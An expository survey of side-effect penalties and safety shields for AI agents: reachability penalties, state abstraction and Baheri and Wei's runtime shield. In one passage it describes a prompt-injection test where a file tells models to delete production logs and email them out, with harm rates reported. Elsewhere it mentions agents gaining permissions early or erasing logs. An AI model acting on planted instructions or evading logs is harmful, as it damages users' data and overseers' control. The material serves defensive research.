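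*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models can undo changes to an agent's own software, meaning the program around the model, including its prompts, tools, settings, files and network connections. For each of 600 tasks, a model wrote an edit, a routine to record the old values and a routine to restore them. For example, if an edit raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the undo routine has to use the recorded value to set it back to 30. If the setting didn't exist before the edit, the routine has to delete it.

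The test for whether two states were the same was close to the content standard. It compared files by their hashes and ignored timestamps and internal file numbers, but it required the filters that requests pass through to be in the same order. Each undo routine had to work from many different starting states.

Of the 600 edits, 478 achieved their purpose, but 197 of those (41%) failed the undo test. Most of the 197 were reversible with a better undo routine. Sah and colleagues wrote a program with fixed rules and full access to the earlier state. It could undo 48 of the edits using basic commands for settings, prompts, tools and request routing, and 191 when it also had commands for files, connections, event handlers and the order of filters. The last six failed because of flaws in the program's rules, so they may be reversible too.

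Reachability assumes the agent acts as well as possible, so at least 191 of the earlier states were still reachable with the larger set of commands. A penalty that instead estimated reachability from the model's own first attempts would treat all 197 edits as irreversible.

The researchers then gave a model up to four attempts to repair each undo routine, with one of two kinds of feedback. Coarse feedback identified the affected part of the software and the type of fault. Detailed feedback added the exact location of each remaining difference, the order of the edit's effects and other observations. The table gives the number of successful repairs.

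| Edits | Feedback | Basic commands | Extra commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 that basic commands could undo | Coarse | 0 | 38 |
| 48 that basic commands could undo | Detailed | 38 | 34 |
| 143 that needed extra commands | Coarse | 0 | 142 |
| 143 that needed extra commands | Detailed | 0 | 133 |

With basic commands, detailed feedback raised the success rate on the 48 edits from 0% to 79%. The exact locations may have caused much of this improvement, but Sah and colleagues didn't test them separately from the other details. With the extra commands, detailed feedback slightly reduced the number of repairs. A smaller test on another model reproduced the benefit with basic commands but not the reduction with the extra ones.

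Saving the old values of whatever an edit touched worked better than having a model write an undo routine. On 300 new tasks, Sah and colleagues made a second, legitimate change after the first edit, then tried to undo only the first. When the two changes affected different parts of the software, restoring the saved values succeeded in all 300 tasks, and the model's routines succeeded in 243. When both changes affected the same part, restoring the saved values succeeded in 159 and the model's routines in 131. Restoring a full snapshot never succeeded, because it also erased the second change.

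A reachability penalty has the same problem if getting back means restoring the whole starting snapshot. That would erase everything other people had done since, whereas the do-nothing baseline includes their later work. The experiment covers only state inside the modelled software, so it doesn't test edits that affect outside services.

### Giving credit for getting close

All the standards so far give a yes-or-no answer. In an appendix to their paper, Krakovna and colleagues define a graded version of reachability for large environments, where an agent might reach a state similar to the target but not the target itself. It uses a distance δ between states, which is 0 for identical states and grows as they become less alike:

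R_δ(x; s) = max over π of Σ (1 − γᵣ) · γᵣᵗ · E[e^(−δ(xₜ, s))]

The sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, and xₜ is the state after the agent follows policy π for t steps from x. At each step the agent gets a credit of e^(−δ), which is 1 at distance 0, about 0.90 at 0.1 and about 0.37 at 1. The factors (1 − γᵣ) · γᵣᵗ add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of this credit over time. The undiscounted version uses the credit the agent can maintain in the long run.

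Krakovna and colleagues prove that an all-or-nothing distance, 0 for the exact target and infinite for everything else, yields ordinary reachability. The proof assumes that the agent can stay at the target. If δ includes a ticking clock, the agent can match the target for only one step, and with γᵣ = 0.99 its score is at most 0.01. A designer should therefore leave clocks out of δ.

All four standards can be special cases of δ. For the content standard, δ is 0 when the content matches and infinite otherwise. A designer can also combine the standards by adding a fixed amount for each one the state fails. Suppose the amounts are 0.01 for different bits, 0.1 for different content, 1 for different behaviour and 4 for knowledge that others have gained. The table gives the undiscounted unreachability penalty after the best repair the agent can make.

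| Case | Penalty with exact bits | Penalty with exact behaviour and knowledge | δ | Graded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File restored from a backup | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Credential replaced | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Remote document recreated, old links broken | 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Secret leaked | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.98 |

The graded penalty can also reflect the amount of damage. If each permanently deleted file adds 0.1 to δ, losing one file gives a penalty of about 0.10 and losing ten gives 0.63, whereas the exact penalty reaches 1 after the first file. But the graded penalty also levels off as δ grows. A second leak would raise δ from 4 to 8 but the penalty only from 0.982 to 0.9997.

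Relative reachability changes similarly. Suppose two states of the four-state machine are at distance δ when they differ only in the data file. The penalty for deleting the data then falls from 0.5 to 0.5 · (1 − e^(−δ)), which is about 0.32 at δ = 1 and 0.05 at δ = 0.1.

The distance δ has to reflect the importance of a change rather than its size. If δ counted changed bytes, losing a short encryption key would count as a smaller change than re-saving a video, even if the key was the only way to open the owner's files. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of δ open, and their gridworld experiments use only exact reachability.

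## How does the choice of abstraction change which effects are penalised, and by how much?

Once a designer has decided which states count as the same, the size of every penalty follows by arithmetic. Two sensible descriptions of the same machine can give penalties that differ by a factor of five. With undiscounted reachability and an abstraction φ, the relative reachability penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S_φ|) · Σ max(R(φ(s′); c) − R(φ(s); c), 0)

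where s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline and the sum runs over all cells c.

### Changes inside a cell

This formula depends on the full states only through their descriptions. If φ(s) = φ(s′), the two reachabilities in each difference are equal, so the penalty is 0. The unreachability penalty is also 0, because a cell is always reachable from itself.

Making a description coarser can add unpenalised changes but can't remove any. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call one abstraction finer than another if the coarser one also merges every pair of states that the finer one merges. Any change within a cell of the finer description is therefore also within a cell of the coarser one. The remaining penalties can rise or fall. For example, dropping the one-bit log from the description of the four-state machine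 raises the penalty for deleting the data from 3/8 to 1/2.

An unpenalised change can still lead to a loss later. Suppose the description records only whether the data file is intact, and the agent edits a schedule so that tonight's clean-up job deletes the file. The edit itself has no penalty. Under the inaction baseline, the agent receives a penalty tonight, because the file would have survived if the agent had done nothing. But the agent never receives one under the stepwise baseline, because skipping only its latest command wouldn't stop the job.

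Krakovna and colleagues handle delayed effects with inaction rollouts. They simulate the actual state and the baseline forward with the agent doing nothing, and compare reachability along the two futures. This detects the edited schedule if the designer runs two full machines forward and then describes the results. If the rollouts start from the descriptions, both start in the same cell and produce the same future, so the penalty is still 0.

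### Nine files, described in two ways

Suppose a folder holds nine files, which the agent can delete but never restore. One description lists which files survive, so it has 2⁹ = 512 cells. At the start the agent can reach all of them, since it can delete any selection of files. After k deletions it can reach only the selections from the remaining 9 − k files, and there are 2^(9−k) of those. The penalty is

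(2⁹ − 2^(9−k)) / 2⁹ = 1 − 2^(−k)

Another description records only how many files survive. It has ten cells, from 0 to 9, and after k deletions the agent can reach 10 − k of them, so the penalty is k/10.

| Files deleted | Penalty if the description lists the survivors | Penalty if it counts them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.984 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.998 | 0.9 |

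With the list, each deletion adds half as much to the penalty as the one before, so an agent that has already deleted three files adds only about 0.12 by deleting the other six. With the count, deleting those six adds 0.6.

This can change what the agent does. Suppose the user wants three files deleted, which earns the agent a reward of 10, and each further deletion earns 0.05 because it frees some disk space. The penalty applies once, at the end, with a weight β of 2. With the list, deleting the six extra files earns 0.30 and adds about 0.25 to the weighted penalty, so the agent empties the folder. With the count, deleting each extra file earns 0.05 and adds 0.20 to the weighted penalty, so the agent keeps all six.

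Raising β above 2.44 would save the six files here, but the β needed doubles with every file the task requires the agent to delete. After a routine clean-up of 100 files, the penalty for destroying everything else in the folder is at most 2^(−100), so no practical β would be large enough.

The same happens with vases. If the state lists each vase separately, the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one and just under 1 for breaking a hundred. This encoding restores most of the insensitivity that Krakovna and colleagues wanted to remove.

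A count ignores which files survive. Suppose a scheduled job would have deleted an old download, and the agent saves the download but deletes the user's thesis. Eight files survive either way, so the penalty under the count is 0. Under the list it is 1/4, because the agent can no longer reach the 128 selections that include the thesis but not the download. Krakovna and colleagues get the same 1/4 for an agent that breaks one of two vases when the other is broken in the baseline. The penalty under the count also depends on the size of the collection. Deleting one file from a folder of 100,000 gives a penalty of about 0.00001 under the count, but 0.5 under the list, whatever the folder's size.

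### Adding a variable

Designers often add variables to a description as a precaution. Whether a new variable changes the existing penalties depends on what the agent can do with it.

Adding the new variable multiplies the penalty by b, the share of the variable's values that the agent can reach from its current value, provided that two conditions hold. The variable must be independent of the rest, meaning that no command changes both and neither affects what commands do to the other. It must also have the same value in the actual state and the baseline. If the variable has m values, each cell that the agent had lost becomes m cells, of which only b · m were reachable from the baseline. The number of lost cells therefore grows by a factor of b · m, while the total number of cells grows by a factor of m.

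If the agent can always set and reset an added variable, b is 1 and the penalty stays the same. For example, adding a volume control with ten levels to the four-state machine gives 40 states. Deleting the data makes 20 of them unreachable, so the penalty is still 0.5.

For a file that is already gone, b is 1/2, because "present" is no longer reachable. Each of the three deleted files therefore halves the penalty for whatever happens next, which is why the penalty for the last six files in the folder is only 1/8 of 0.984, or 0.12. Options that the agent never had have the same effect, so a description that lists fifty optional features, none of which the agent can turn on, divides every other penalty by 2⁵⁰.

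A log that every command fills isn't independent of anything. Take a machine with n states, all reachable from the start, and add a one-bit log that no command can empty. Suppose the agent can also revisit every state with the log filled. Then n + 1 of the 2n new states are reachable from the start. After a command that leaves m of the old states reachable, the agent can reach m of the new ones, so the penalty is

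(n + 1 − m) / 2n = d/2 + 1/(2n)

where d = (n − m)/n is the penalty without the log. With n = 4 this gives the earlier figures of 1/8 for clearing the cache and 3/8 for deleting the data. On a larger machine the charge for harmless commands almost disappears, but the charge for real damage is still only half of what it was.

### How a permanent loss can look recoverable

So far the reachabilities themselves have been correct. A coarse description can also make them wrong.

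Suppose we again describe the four-state machine only as "cache present" or "cache absent", and the agent deletes the data and then clears the cache. The cache can never come back, so the agent can no longer reach one of the two descriptions, and the penalty should be 0.5. A model built on these two descriptions can easily give 0 instead.

Krakovna and colleagues filled in a table from the agent's moves and treated each recorded move as available from then on, which assumes a deterministic environment. With the coarse description, a single successful rebuild early in training adds a route from "cache absent" to "cache present", and that route stays in the table after the data file is gone.

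A probabilistic model does no better, because in the model an agent that keeps retrying is certain to succeed. If each rebuild has a 1% chance of succeeding, reachability in the model is 1 without discounting and about 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.99, but on the actual machine it is 0.

The underlying problem is that the description has lost the Markov property, meaning that the current description and action no longer determine the probabilities of what comes next. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four states, two of which the abstraction merges. Taking a particular action from the merged cell leads to one of the other cells with probability 0.5, but the probability is 1 if the previous cell and action are also known. The 0.5 depends on how often the agent visits each of the merged states, so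 it changes with the agent's behaviour. On the two-cell machine, an agent that rarely deletes data during training will produce a model in which rebuilding nearly always works.

Remembering the last few steps doesn't necessarily help. In the same example, the agent can repeat an action any number of times before the forgotten difference matters, so no fixed length of memory is enough. Likewise, whether a rebuild works may depend on a deletion a thousand commands earlier. A designer can look for such failures by testing whether history improves predictions.

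### Over-approximation in program verification

Researchers who prove programs correct also merge states, and they deliberately allow the same false paths. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, one cell leads to another if any state in the first leads to any state in the second. The paper illustrates this with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If the abstraction merges green and yellow into "go", then "go" can follow "go", and the abstract light can stay on "go" forever, even though the real light always returns to red.

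The abstract system can do everything the real one can, and more. That is safe when the aim is to show that a program never crashes, because a crash that is unreachable in the abstract system is also unreachable in the real one. But it is dangerous for a reachability penalty, because if the model overestimates what the agent can reach from the actual state, a permanent loss goes unpenalised. Overestimating what is reachable from the baseline inflates the penalty instead.

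Tracking variables one at a time causes the same error. *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier, Brafman and Geib, 2013) describes a switch that flips ten lights at once. Only two configurations of the lights are reachable, but an analysis that treats each light separately would allow 1,024. The paper's algorithm can also rule out impossible pairs or triples of values, though each step up takes longer. In a manufacturing example with 31 yes-or-no variables, checking only single values gave an estimate of 2.1 million reachable states in 0.04 seconds on a workstation of the time. Ruling out pairs reduced the estimate to about 397,000 in three minutes, and ruling out triples reduced it to about 273,000 in nearly two hours. The algorithm never rules out a reachable state, so its remaining errors all make the machine look more recoverable than it is.

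### Grouping states that behave alike

State abstraction theory gives an exact condition under which merging states does no such harm. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) calls a partition homogeneous if, for each action, all states in a block have the same probability of moving to each other block. Grouping states like this is called bisimulation. The paper also gives an algorithm that starts from any partition and finds the coarsest homogeneous one that refines it. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains the basic step, which is to find a block whose members behave differently and split it.

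Applied to the two-cell machine, the algorithm recovers the missing data file:

1. The cell "cache absent" contains B, from which rebuilding restores the cache, and D, from which it fails. The algorithm splits them.
2. The cell "cache present" contains A and C. Clearing the cache now leads from A to B and from C to D, which are different cells, so the algorithm splits these too.

The result is the original four states, even though no one specified that a data file exists. The algorithm does need access to the full transitions and a starting partition with more than one block. If all states start in a single block, every action leads back to that block, so there is nothing to split.

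*Decision-Theoretic Planning* derives the starting partition from the task's rewards, which would be a poor choice for a side-effect penalty. If the task is to free disk space, the algorithm keeps the distinctions that affect disk space and can treat a folder of family photographs and a folder of random bytes of the same size as equivalent. The starting partition has to separate states that differ in what people care about, and bisimulation then adds any other distinctions needed to predict those differences.

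Exact bisimulation is also very strict. Allen and colleagues point out that it has to hold for any way the agent might behave, including ways it never would. The natural reply is to merge states that behave nearly alike, but this works badly for reachability. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* covers the case where merged states differ by at most ε in their rewards and transition probabilities. A plan made on the abstract model then loses at most

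2ε · (1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

when the agent carries it out in the real environment. The best possible score for reaching a target is 1, so a bound above 1 is useless. With only four states and γ = 0.99, ε has to be below about one part in eight million. In the undiscounted case, no error above 0 is small enough.

A sharper proof couldn't remove this problem entirely. If a repair always fails in one state and works 1% of the time in another, the states' transition probabilities differ by only 0.01, but their undiscounted reachabilities are 0 and 1. Discounting reduces the difference in reachability, which is one reason to use it with an approximate description.

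Bisimulation metrics replace the yes-or-no grouping with a distance. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) introduces them because states count as equivalent only if their probabilities agree exactly. In principle, such a metric could supply the distance δ for graded reachability. But according to *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019), the usual calculation requires listing every state, and the metrics can be too pessimistic because they use worst-case differences. The paper proposes approximating them with samples and neural networks.

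Two state representations can both describe reachability accurately and still give different penalties. In the nine-file folder, the list and the count both give correct reachabilities. The count does so because, from any state with k surviving files, the agent can reach every count from 0 to k and no higher one. Yet deleting one file has a penalty of 0.5 with the list and 0.1 with the count. Testing their accuracy can't settle which one to use, because that depends on how bad each loss is.

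### Weights on states

Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states. Their general formula for penalties of this kind is

d(s; s′) = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

Each x is something the agent might attain, such as a state. Vₓ measures how well the agent can attain it, wₓ is its weight, and f determines whether gains count as well as losses.

Suitable weights can correct the penalty's scale, but giving the most weight to the states people like best doesn't work for the nine files. People like the state with all nine files best. If that state carries all the weight, the result is the unreachability penalty, which is 1 after the first deletion and never rises again.

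A better choice puts weight only on the nine states in which a single file survives. Deleting file i makes the state "only file i survives" unreachable but leaves the other eight reachable, since the agent could still delete everything else. If that state has weight vᵢ, the penalty is the sum of vᵢ over the deleted files. The thesis can then have a larger weight than the download, and deleting a file adds the same penalty whether it is deleted first or last. However, this choice is odd because it puts all the weight on states that nobody wants.

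This makes it hard to see how people could supply the weights directly. If asked to rate states, they would probably rate the nearly empty folders lowest. There are also too many states to rate, with 512 for nine files and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. No weights can make the formula penalise a change inside a cell, because every difference there is already 0. Weights also can't correct errors in the model's reachability values.

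### A separate charge for each variable

The designer can get the same result more easily by penalising each variable separately. The penalty for a variable is the fraction of its values that the agent can no longer reach, multiplied by a weight for that variable. The total penalty is the sum over all variables. Deleting file i makes one of its two values unreachable, so it adds wᵢ/2, whatever has happened to the other files. For nine files, the designer has to set nine weights. A one-bit log adds its own penalty without changing the others, and the designer can set its weight to 0.

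Separate penalties still have to be computed from one joint model. On the four-state machine, the penalty for the cache depends on whether the data file exists. If the designer models the cache alone, rebuilding it appears to work even when the data file is missing, so the model again contains a false path. Similarly, the log has to stay in the model if any program's behaviour depends on it, even if it has zero weight in the penalty.

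Penalising each variable separately also misses lost combinations. Suppose the agent permanently fills part of a disk, so that the user can unpack either of two projects but no longer both. Each project can still be packed or unpacked, so both penalties are 0. A penalty on whole states would be 1/4, because one of the four combinations is no longer reachable. The designer can add "both projects are unpacked" as another variable, but only if they think of it beforehand. Missing some combinations is still a smaller problem than the halving of every later penalty under the whole-state penalty, so separate penalties are the better default for a machine with many files.

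### Refining the description where it fails

False paths need a different remedy, which is to find where the description is too coarse and split it there. One way to find these places is to calculate a range for each reachability instead of a single number. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 2013) treats an approximate partition as representing a family of possible models. *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) turns the uncertainty into a game in which one player chooses which full state in the cell the machine is in, and the other chooses the action. The game gives a lower bound on the best achievable reachability if the first player tries to block the agent, and an upper bound if the first player tries to help.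 The paper proves that the true value lies between the two bounds and that a finer partition never widens the gap.

On the two-cell machine, the lower and upper bounds on the reachability of "cache present" from "cache absent" are 0 and 1. A cautious penalty would use the upper bound for the baseline and the lower bound for the actual state. It would never understate a loss in how reachable the cells are, but it would give a penalty of 0.5 for clearing the cache even when the data file is intact. The designer can see from the wide gap between the bounds that "cache absent" should be split.

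The bounds can be tight with very few cells. Kattenbelt and colleagues modelled a protocol by which a device chooses its own network address. They reduced 838,905 states to 881 and bounded the longest expected completion time between 8.12 and 8.30; the exact value was 8.23. However, their prototype built the full model before shrinking it, which isn't possible for a computer whose states nobody has listed. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also evaluates its abstractions partly by the gap between worst-case and best-case values, but it builds them for a given reachability question, and relative reachability involves one such question for every cell.

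When the abstract system produces a path to an error, Clarke and colleagues check whether the real system can follow it. If not, they refine the abstraction by splitting the cell where the path fails. Finding the coarsest split that removes the false path is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so they use a quicker method that gives a good enough split. With three rounds of refinement, their procedure found a subtle error in a Fujitsu chip design that their earlier tools couldn't handle.

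A designer could do something similar with a copy of the agent's machine. If the model predicts that "rebuild cache" will work but the command fails on the copy, the state "cache absent" needs to be split. This test takes one command and doesn't require a list of all the states.

Each split also changes the scale of the penalties. Going from two cells to four raises the penalty for deleting the data from 0 to 0.5, and the penalty for then also clearing the cache from 0.5 to 0.75. A weight β tuned on the old description may therefore no longer suit the new one. Naiff and Goel warn more generally that a measure of impact can stop matching what people mean by impact when the agent's model of the world becomes more detailed. Penalising each variable separately limits this, because a new variable then adds its own penalty and leaves the others unchanged.

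This kind of refinement splits a state only when a prediction fails. If the description omits the user's photographs and the agent overwrites them, no program on the machine behaves differently and every repair in the model still works. No prediction fails, so the state is not split, and the penalty stays at 0 until someone adds the photographs to the description by hand.

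## Can a short list of facts stand in for the whole machine?

Some researchers write the whole description by hand, as a list of facts, but they disagree about how long it should be. A 2015 proposal calls for millions or billions of entries, while a 2026 experiment with an agent that works on files uses four.

### Billions of variables

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, the 2015 proposal that Naiff and Goel formalised, Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to keep a powerful AI from changing the world much, whatever its goal. They subtract a weighted measure of impact, R, from the agent's score for the task, as designers do with a reachability penalty. The baseline is a world in which the agent was never switched on. To make such a world possible, they imagine that the start signal passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets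 through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't.

No exact world is possible under both X and ¬X, because a world either contains the running agent or doesn't. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore use coarse graining. They choose a set of variables, write V_w for the values of those variables in world w, and treat two worlds as the same if all the values match. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

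R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The variables should be as varied as possible, for example the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io. The hope is that an agent can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. The agent has to satisfy the constraints on all the variables at once, so a loophole should become harder to find as the list grows. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the agent estimates R from its own predictions.

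The list has to leave out anything that depends directly on whether the agent is switched on. The agent's own electricity use, for example, would differ between X and ¬X even if the agent did nothing else. On a computer, the designer would leave out the agent's transcript and process number for the same reason. The whole county's electricity use can stay on the list if the agent's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

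This formula measures change, so it doesn't distinguish reversible changes from permanent ones. On the four-state machine, clearing the cache and deleting the data both give R = 1, because each action makes a cell certain when it was impossible in the baseline.

Noisy variables also make the maximum less sensitive to damage. Suppose the list contains one fact about a data file and 30 random bits, such as part of a session identifier. Without the agent, the file is intact and each of the roughly one billion combinations of bits has a probability of about one in a billion. If the agent deletes the file, the probability of each combination with an intact file falls to 0, so R is only about one in a billion, although the file is certainly gone. Adding up the changes over all cells and halving the total would give 1. Armstrong and Levinstein do allow for "softer" versions of the maximum, and a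 designer could also compare each variable separately. As the formula is written, a longer list can make ordinary damage harder to detect, though R would still be large for an agent that forced the world into one particular cell.

### Chaos and changing features

Lindner and colleagues raise two difficulties with relying on coarse variables. One is that the environment is just as chaotic when it is described coarsely. Small actions can have large effects later, and some of these, such as a change in the weather, show up even in coarse variables. On a computer, one extra command can change which of two background jobs finishes last, and therefore which job's settings remain. The agent would then be penalised for ordinary work.

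Armstrong and Levinstein's partial answer is to compare probabilities instead of outcomes. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed the result, but the AI couldn't have predicted this, so the probability that Alice would win was about the same with either breakfast. Likewise, if each background job finishes last about half the time whatever the agent does, the penalty is close to 0.

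Lindner and colleagues considered this promising, but in 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that used it. SafeLife's measure compares distributions in a similar way, but it scores agents after the fact. The answer also weakens as agents get better at prediction. An agent that can work out which job will finish last no longer assigns equal probabilities, so the penalty returns. Making the agent worse at prediction would be a poor remedy, because it needs to predict side effects to avoid them.

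The other difficulty arises if the penalty uses the agent's own description of the world. A capable agent may change its features to predict better, and the designer then loses control over how fine that description is. On a computer, a separate program can check the listed facts instead, and the agent can plan with any features. The agent must not be able to edit that program or its inputs.

### Asking a person what may change

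People find it much easier to answer questions about a list of facts than to rate states. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, represents the state as a list of features, each of which is free, locked or unknown. The agent may change free features but never locked ones, and it treats unknown features as locked until a person says otherwise.

In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet. Two other routes involve moving a box, which might contain something fragile, and opening a door. The longest route goes around the boxes but still needs the door open. There is also a third box and another closed door, but no good plan would touch them, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

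The algorithm finds the relevant features by planning repeatedly. It first treats every unknown feature as free to change, finds the best plan, and records which features that plan changes. It then locks different combinations of those features and plans again until no new features appear. If the robot can ask about only a few features, it chooses the set that minimizes worst-case regret, which is the most it could lose by not having asked about a different set of the same size.

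Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider an agent that starts without knowing any acceptable plan. It asks one question at a time until it has found such a plan or shown that none exists. Suppose an agent has to free disk space, and both available plans require stopping a database. One plan then compresses old tables, and the other moves the backups. The user permits stopping the database with probability 0.5 and each of the other steps with probability 0.6. These probabilities come from an example in the paper with the same structure. Starting with the step most likely to be allowed takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the database first takes 1.7, because a refusal rules out both plans.

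This approach learns something about what people value without asking them to set weights. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent already has the list of features, that the person understands it, and that only the agent changes the features. The last assumption fails on a computer. The planner rejects any state where a locked feature differs from its starting value, so locking the log brings back the incentive to stop the logger, while leaving it unlocked lets the agent erase the log. A narrower feature, such as "the old log entries are intact", avoids both problems.

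Zhang and colleagues also suggest "revertible" features, which the agent may change as long as it restores them before the episode ends. This is stricter than a reachability penalty, which requires only that the agent be able to restore them.

### From transcript to finite state machine

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) contains the most developed version of the idea for agents built on language models. Such an agent's transcript, the full record of what it has seen and done, can grow without limit. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a few predicates, which are yes-or-no facts about the state, such as "the agent can write files". A fixed number of predicates has a finite number of combinations of answers, and each combination is one abstract state.

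One example predicate is "an irreversible call has executed". This predicate is a latch, meaning that once it becomes true, it stays true. With a latch, a short description can keep the part of the history that matters, which is whether any command was irreversible, without recording every command.

The agent acts by choosing from a finite list of tool calls. One of them, HALT, hands control to a person and ends the task safely. Between the agent and its tools sits a shield, a program that permits only certain calls in each abstract state. The aim is to limit the chance that the agent reaches an unsafe state within T calls. If P gives the probabilities of each call's results, the highest possible chance of harm within k calls is

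V_k(s) = max over permitted a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′)

with V equal to 1 in unsafe states and V₀ equal to 0 in all others. This is the recursion for undiscounted reachability with a limit on the number of steps and harm as the target. The maximum now stands for the worst agent that could be using the tools, whereas in a reachability penalty it stands for an agent doing its best to reach a given state.

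The designer doesn't know P, so the method estimates it from logs:

1. For each pair of abstract state and call, the designer lists the possible results and fixes a number of observations, n₀, before looking at the logs.
2. The method estimates the probabilities of the results from the first n₀ observations of that pair and ignores the rest. Without a fixed number, the agent's earlier results could influence how much data each estimate uses.
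3. It allows for a total error of up to β = √((2/n₀) · ln((2ᵏ − 2) · N/δ)) in each set of estimates. Here k is the number of possible results, N is the number of pairs with uncertain results, and δ is the accepted chance that any of the error ranges is too narrow.
4. If the logs contain fewer than n₀ observations of a pair, any probabilities are allowed for its listed results.
5. The method calculates V with the most harmful probabilities allowed, and forbids calls one at a time until the bound at the starting state is within a chosen budget.

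With confidence 1 − δ, the bound then holds for every agent that uses only permitted calls. The operator can replace the language model without recalculating anything, as long as the tools and their effects stay the same and the predicates satisfy the Markov property.

Baheri and Wei first checked the method on a 7 × 7 grid where they knew the true probabilities. They built shields from 200 sets of logs, and the true worst-case risk was below the calculated bound every time. The bounds averaged about 0.075, well above the average true risk of less than 0.01.

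### The file-system sandbox

Their second environment is a small simulated file system. It has four predicates:

- the agent is in the protected directory, which holds production files;
- it can write files;
- it has received confirmation for the change;
- it has issued a destructive call (a latch).

These make 16 combinations. With six tools (read, write, delete, send, HALT and chmod, which changes permissions), there are 96 pairs of state and call. The agent's task is to write to the production files after receiving confirmation. Each read has a 50% chance of providing that confirmation, and calls misfire 12% of the time.

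The agent can cause harm in two ways. It can use chmod to get into production before it has confirmation, then write or delete. Or it can delete something elsewhere, which sets the latch, and then send data out. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that did neither, so they contained no examples of harm.

Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs and averaged the results over 200 repetitions. The adversary in the table is an agent that tries to do harm using only permitted calls.

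| Shield | Treatment of the logs | Bound on the risk of harm | Adversary's chance of doing harm | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count threshold | Forbids any pair seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Plug-in | Treats the estimated probabilities as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Policy-specific | Considers only the agent that made the logs | 0%, for that agent only | 100% | 0% |
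| Bayesian | Combines the counts with prior assumptions | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's | Assumes the worst where data are missing | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The competent agent completed 99% of its tasks with every shield. The plug-in shield failed because it treated harm as impossible when the logs contained none. Baheri and Wei's shield forbade only about four of the 96 pairs. It could permit many calls that were absent from the logs, since the designer had listed their possible results and none led to harm.

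They then put seven controllers behind this shield: the scripted agent, and Qwen2.5 language models of three sizes (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), each at two settings for the randomness of its replies. Each controller ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of them the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The shield blocked forbidden calls and prompted the model to choose again, and it ended the episode after four blocked calls in a row. The table covers five of the seven controllers.

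| Controller | Harm without shield | Harm with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no randomness | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, no randomness | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no randomness | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with randomness | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

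With the shield in place, none of the seven controllers caused harm across 1,050 episodes. Without it, the 7B model with no randomness caused harm in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes. The shield also made the 3B model more successful. That model tended to change permissions before getting confirmation, and when the shield blocked the call, the model went back for the confirmation.

These models are small and date from 2024, but the bound applies to any agent using the same tools. A greater limitation is that the experiment defines harm by the same four facts that the shield uses, so an episode counts as a success even if the agent writes nonsense to a production file after receiving confirmation. The agent also picks from six tools with known effects, whereas a real shell can run any program. Zhong and colleagues' tests included a code checker that deleted source files, and a catalogue of tool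 calls would probably list running that checker as harmless.

Some facts are also hard to establish. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) contrasts a limit on daily payments, which software can check exactly, with a ban on emailing personal information, which depends on a fallible judgement of what the email contains.

### Testing whether the facts are enough

The bound depends on the Markov property, so Baheri and Wei tested for it in the logs. For each state-call pair with enough data, they compared what happened next across different previous states. If the current facts are sufficient, the previous state shouldn't affect what happens next.

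With all four predicates, none of the 15 testable pairs in the sandbox failed. Removing the confirmation predicate made 4 of 7 testable pairs fail, because each remaining state then covered both agents with confirmation and agents without it, and the previous state helped predict which kind an agent was. The test can therefore detect a missing fact, at least when the fact affects routine work.

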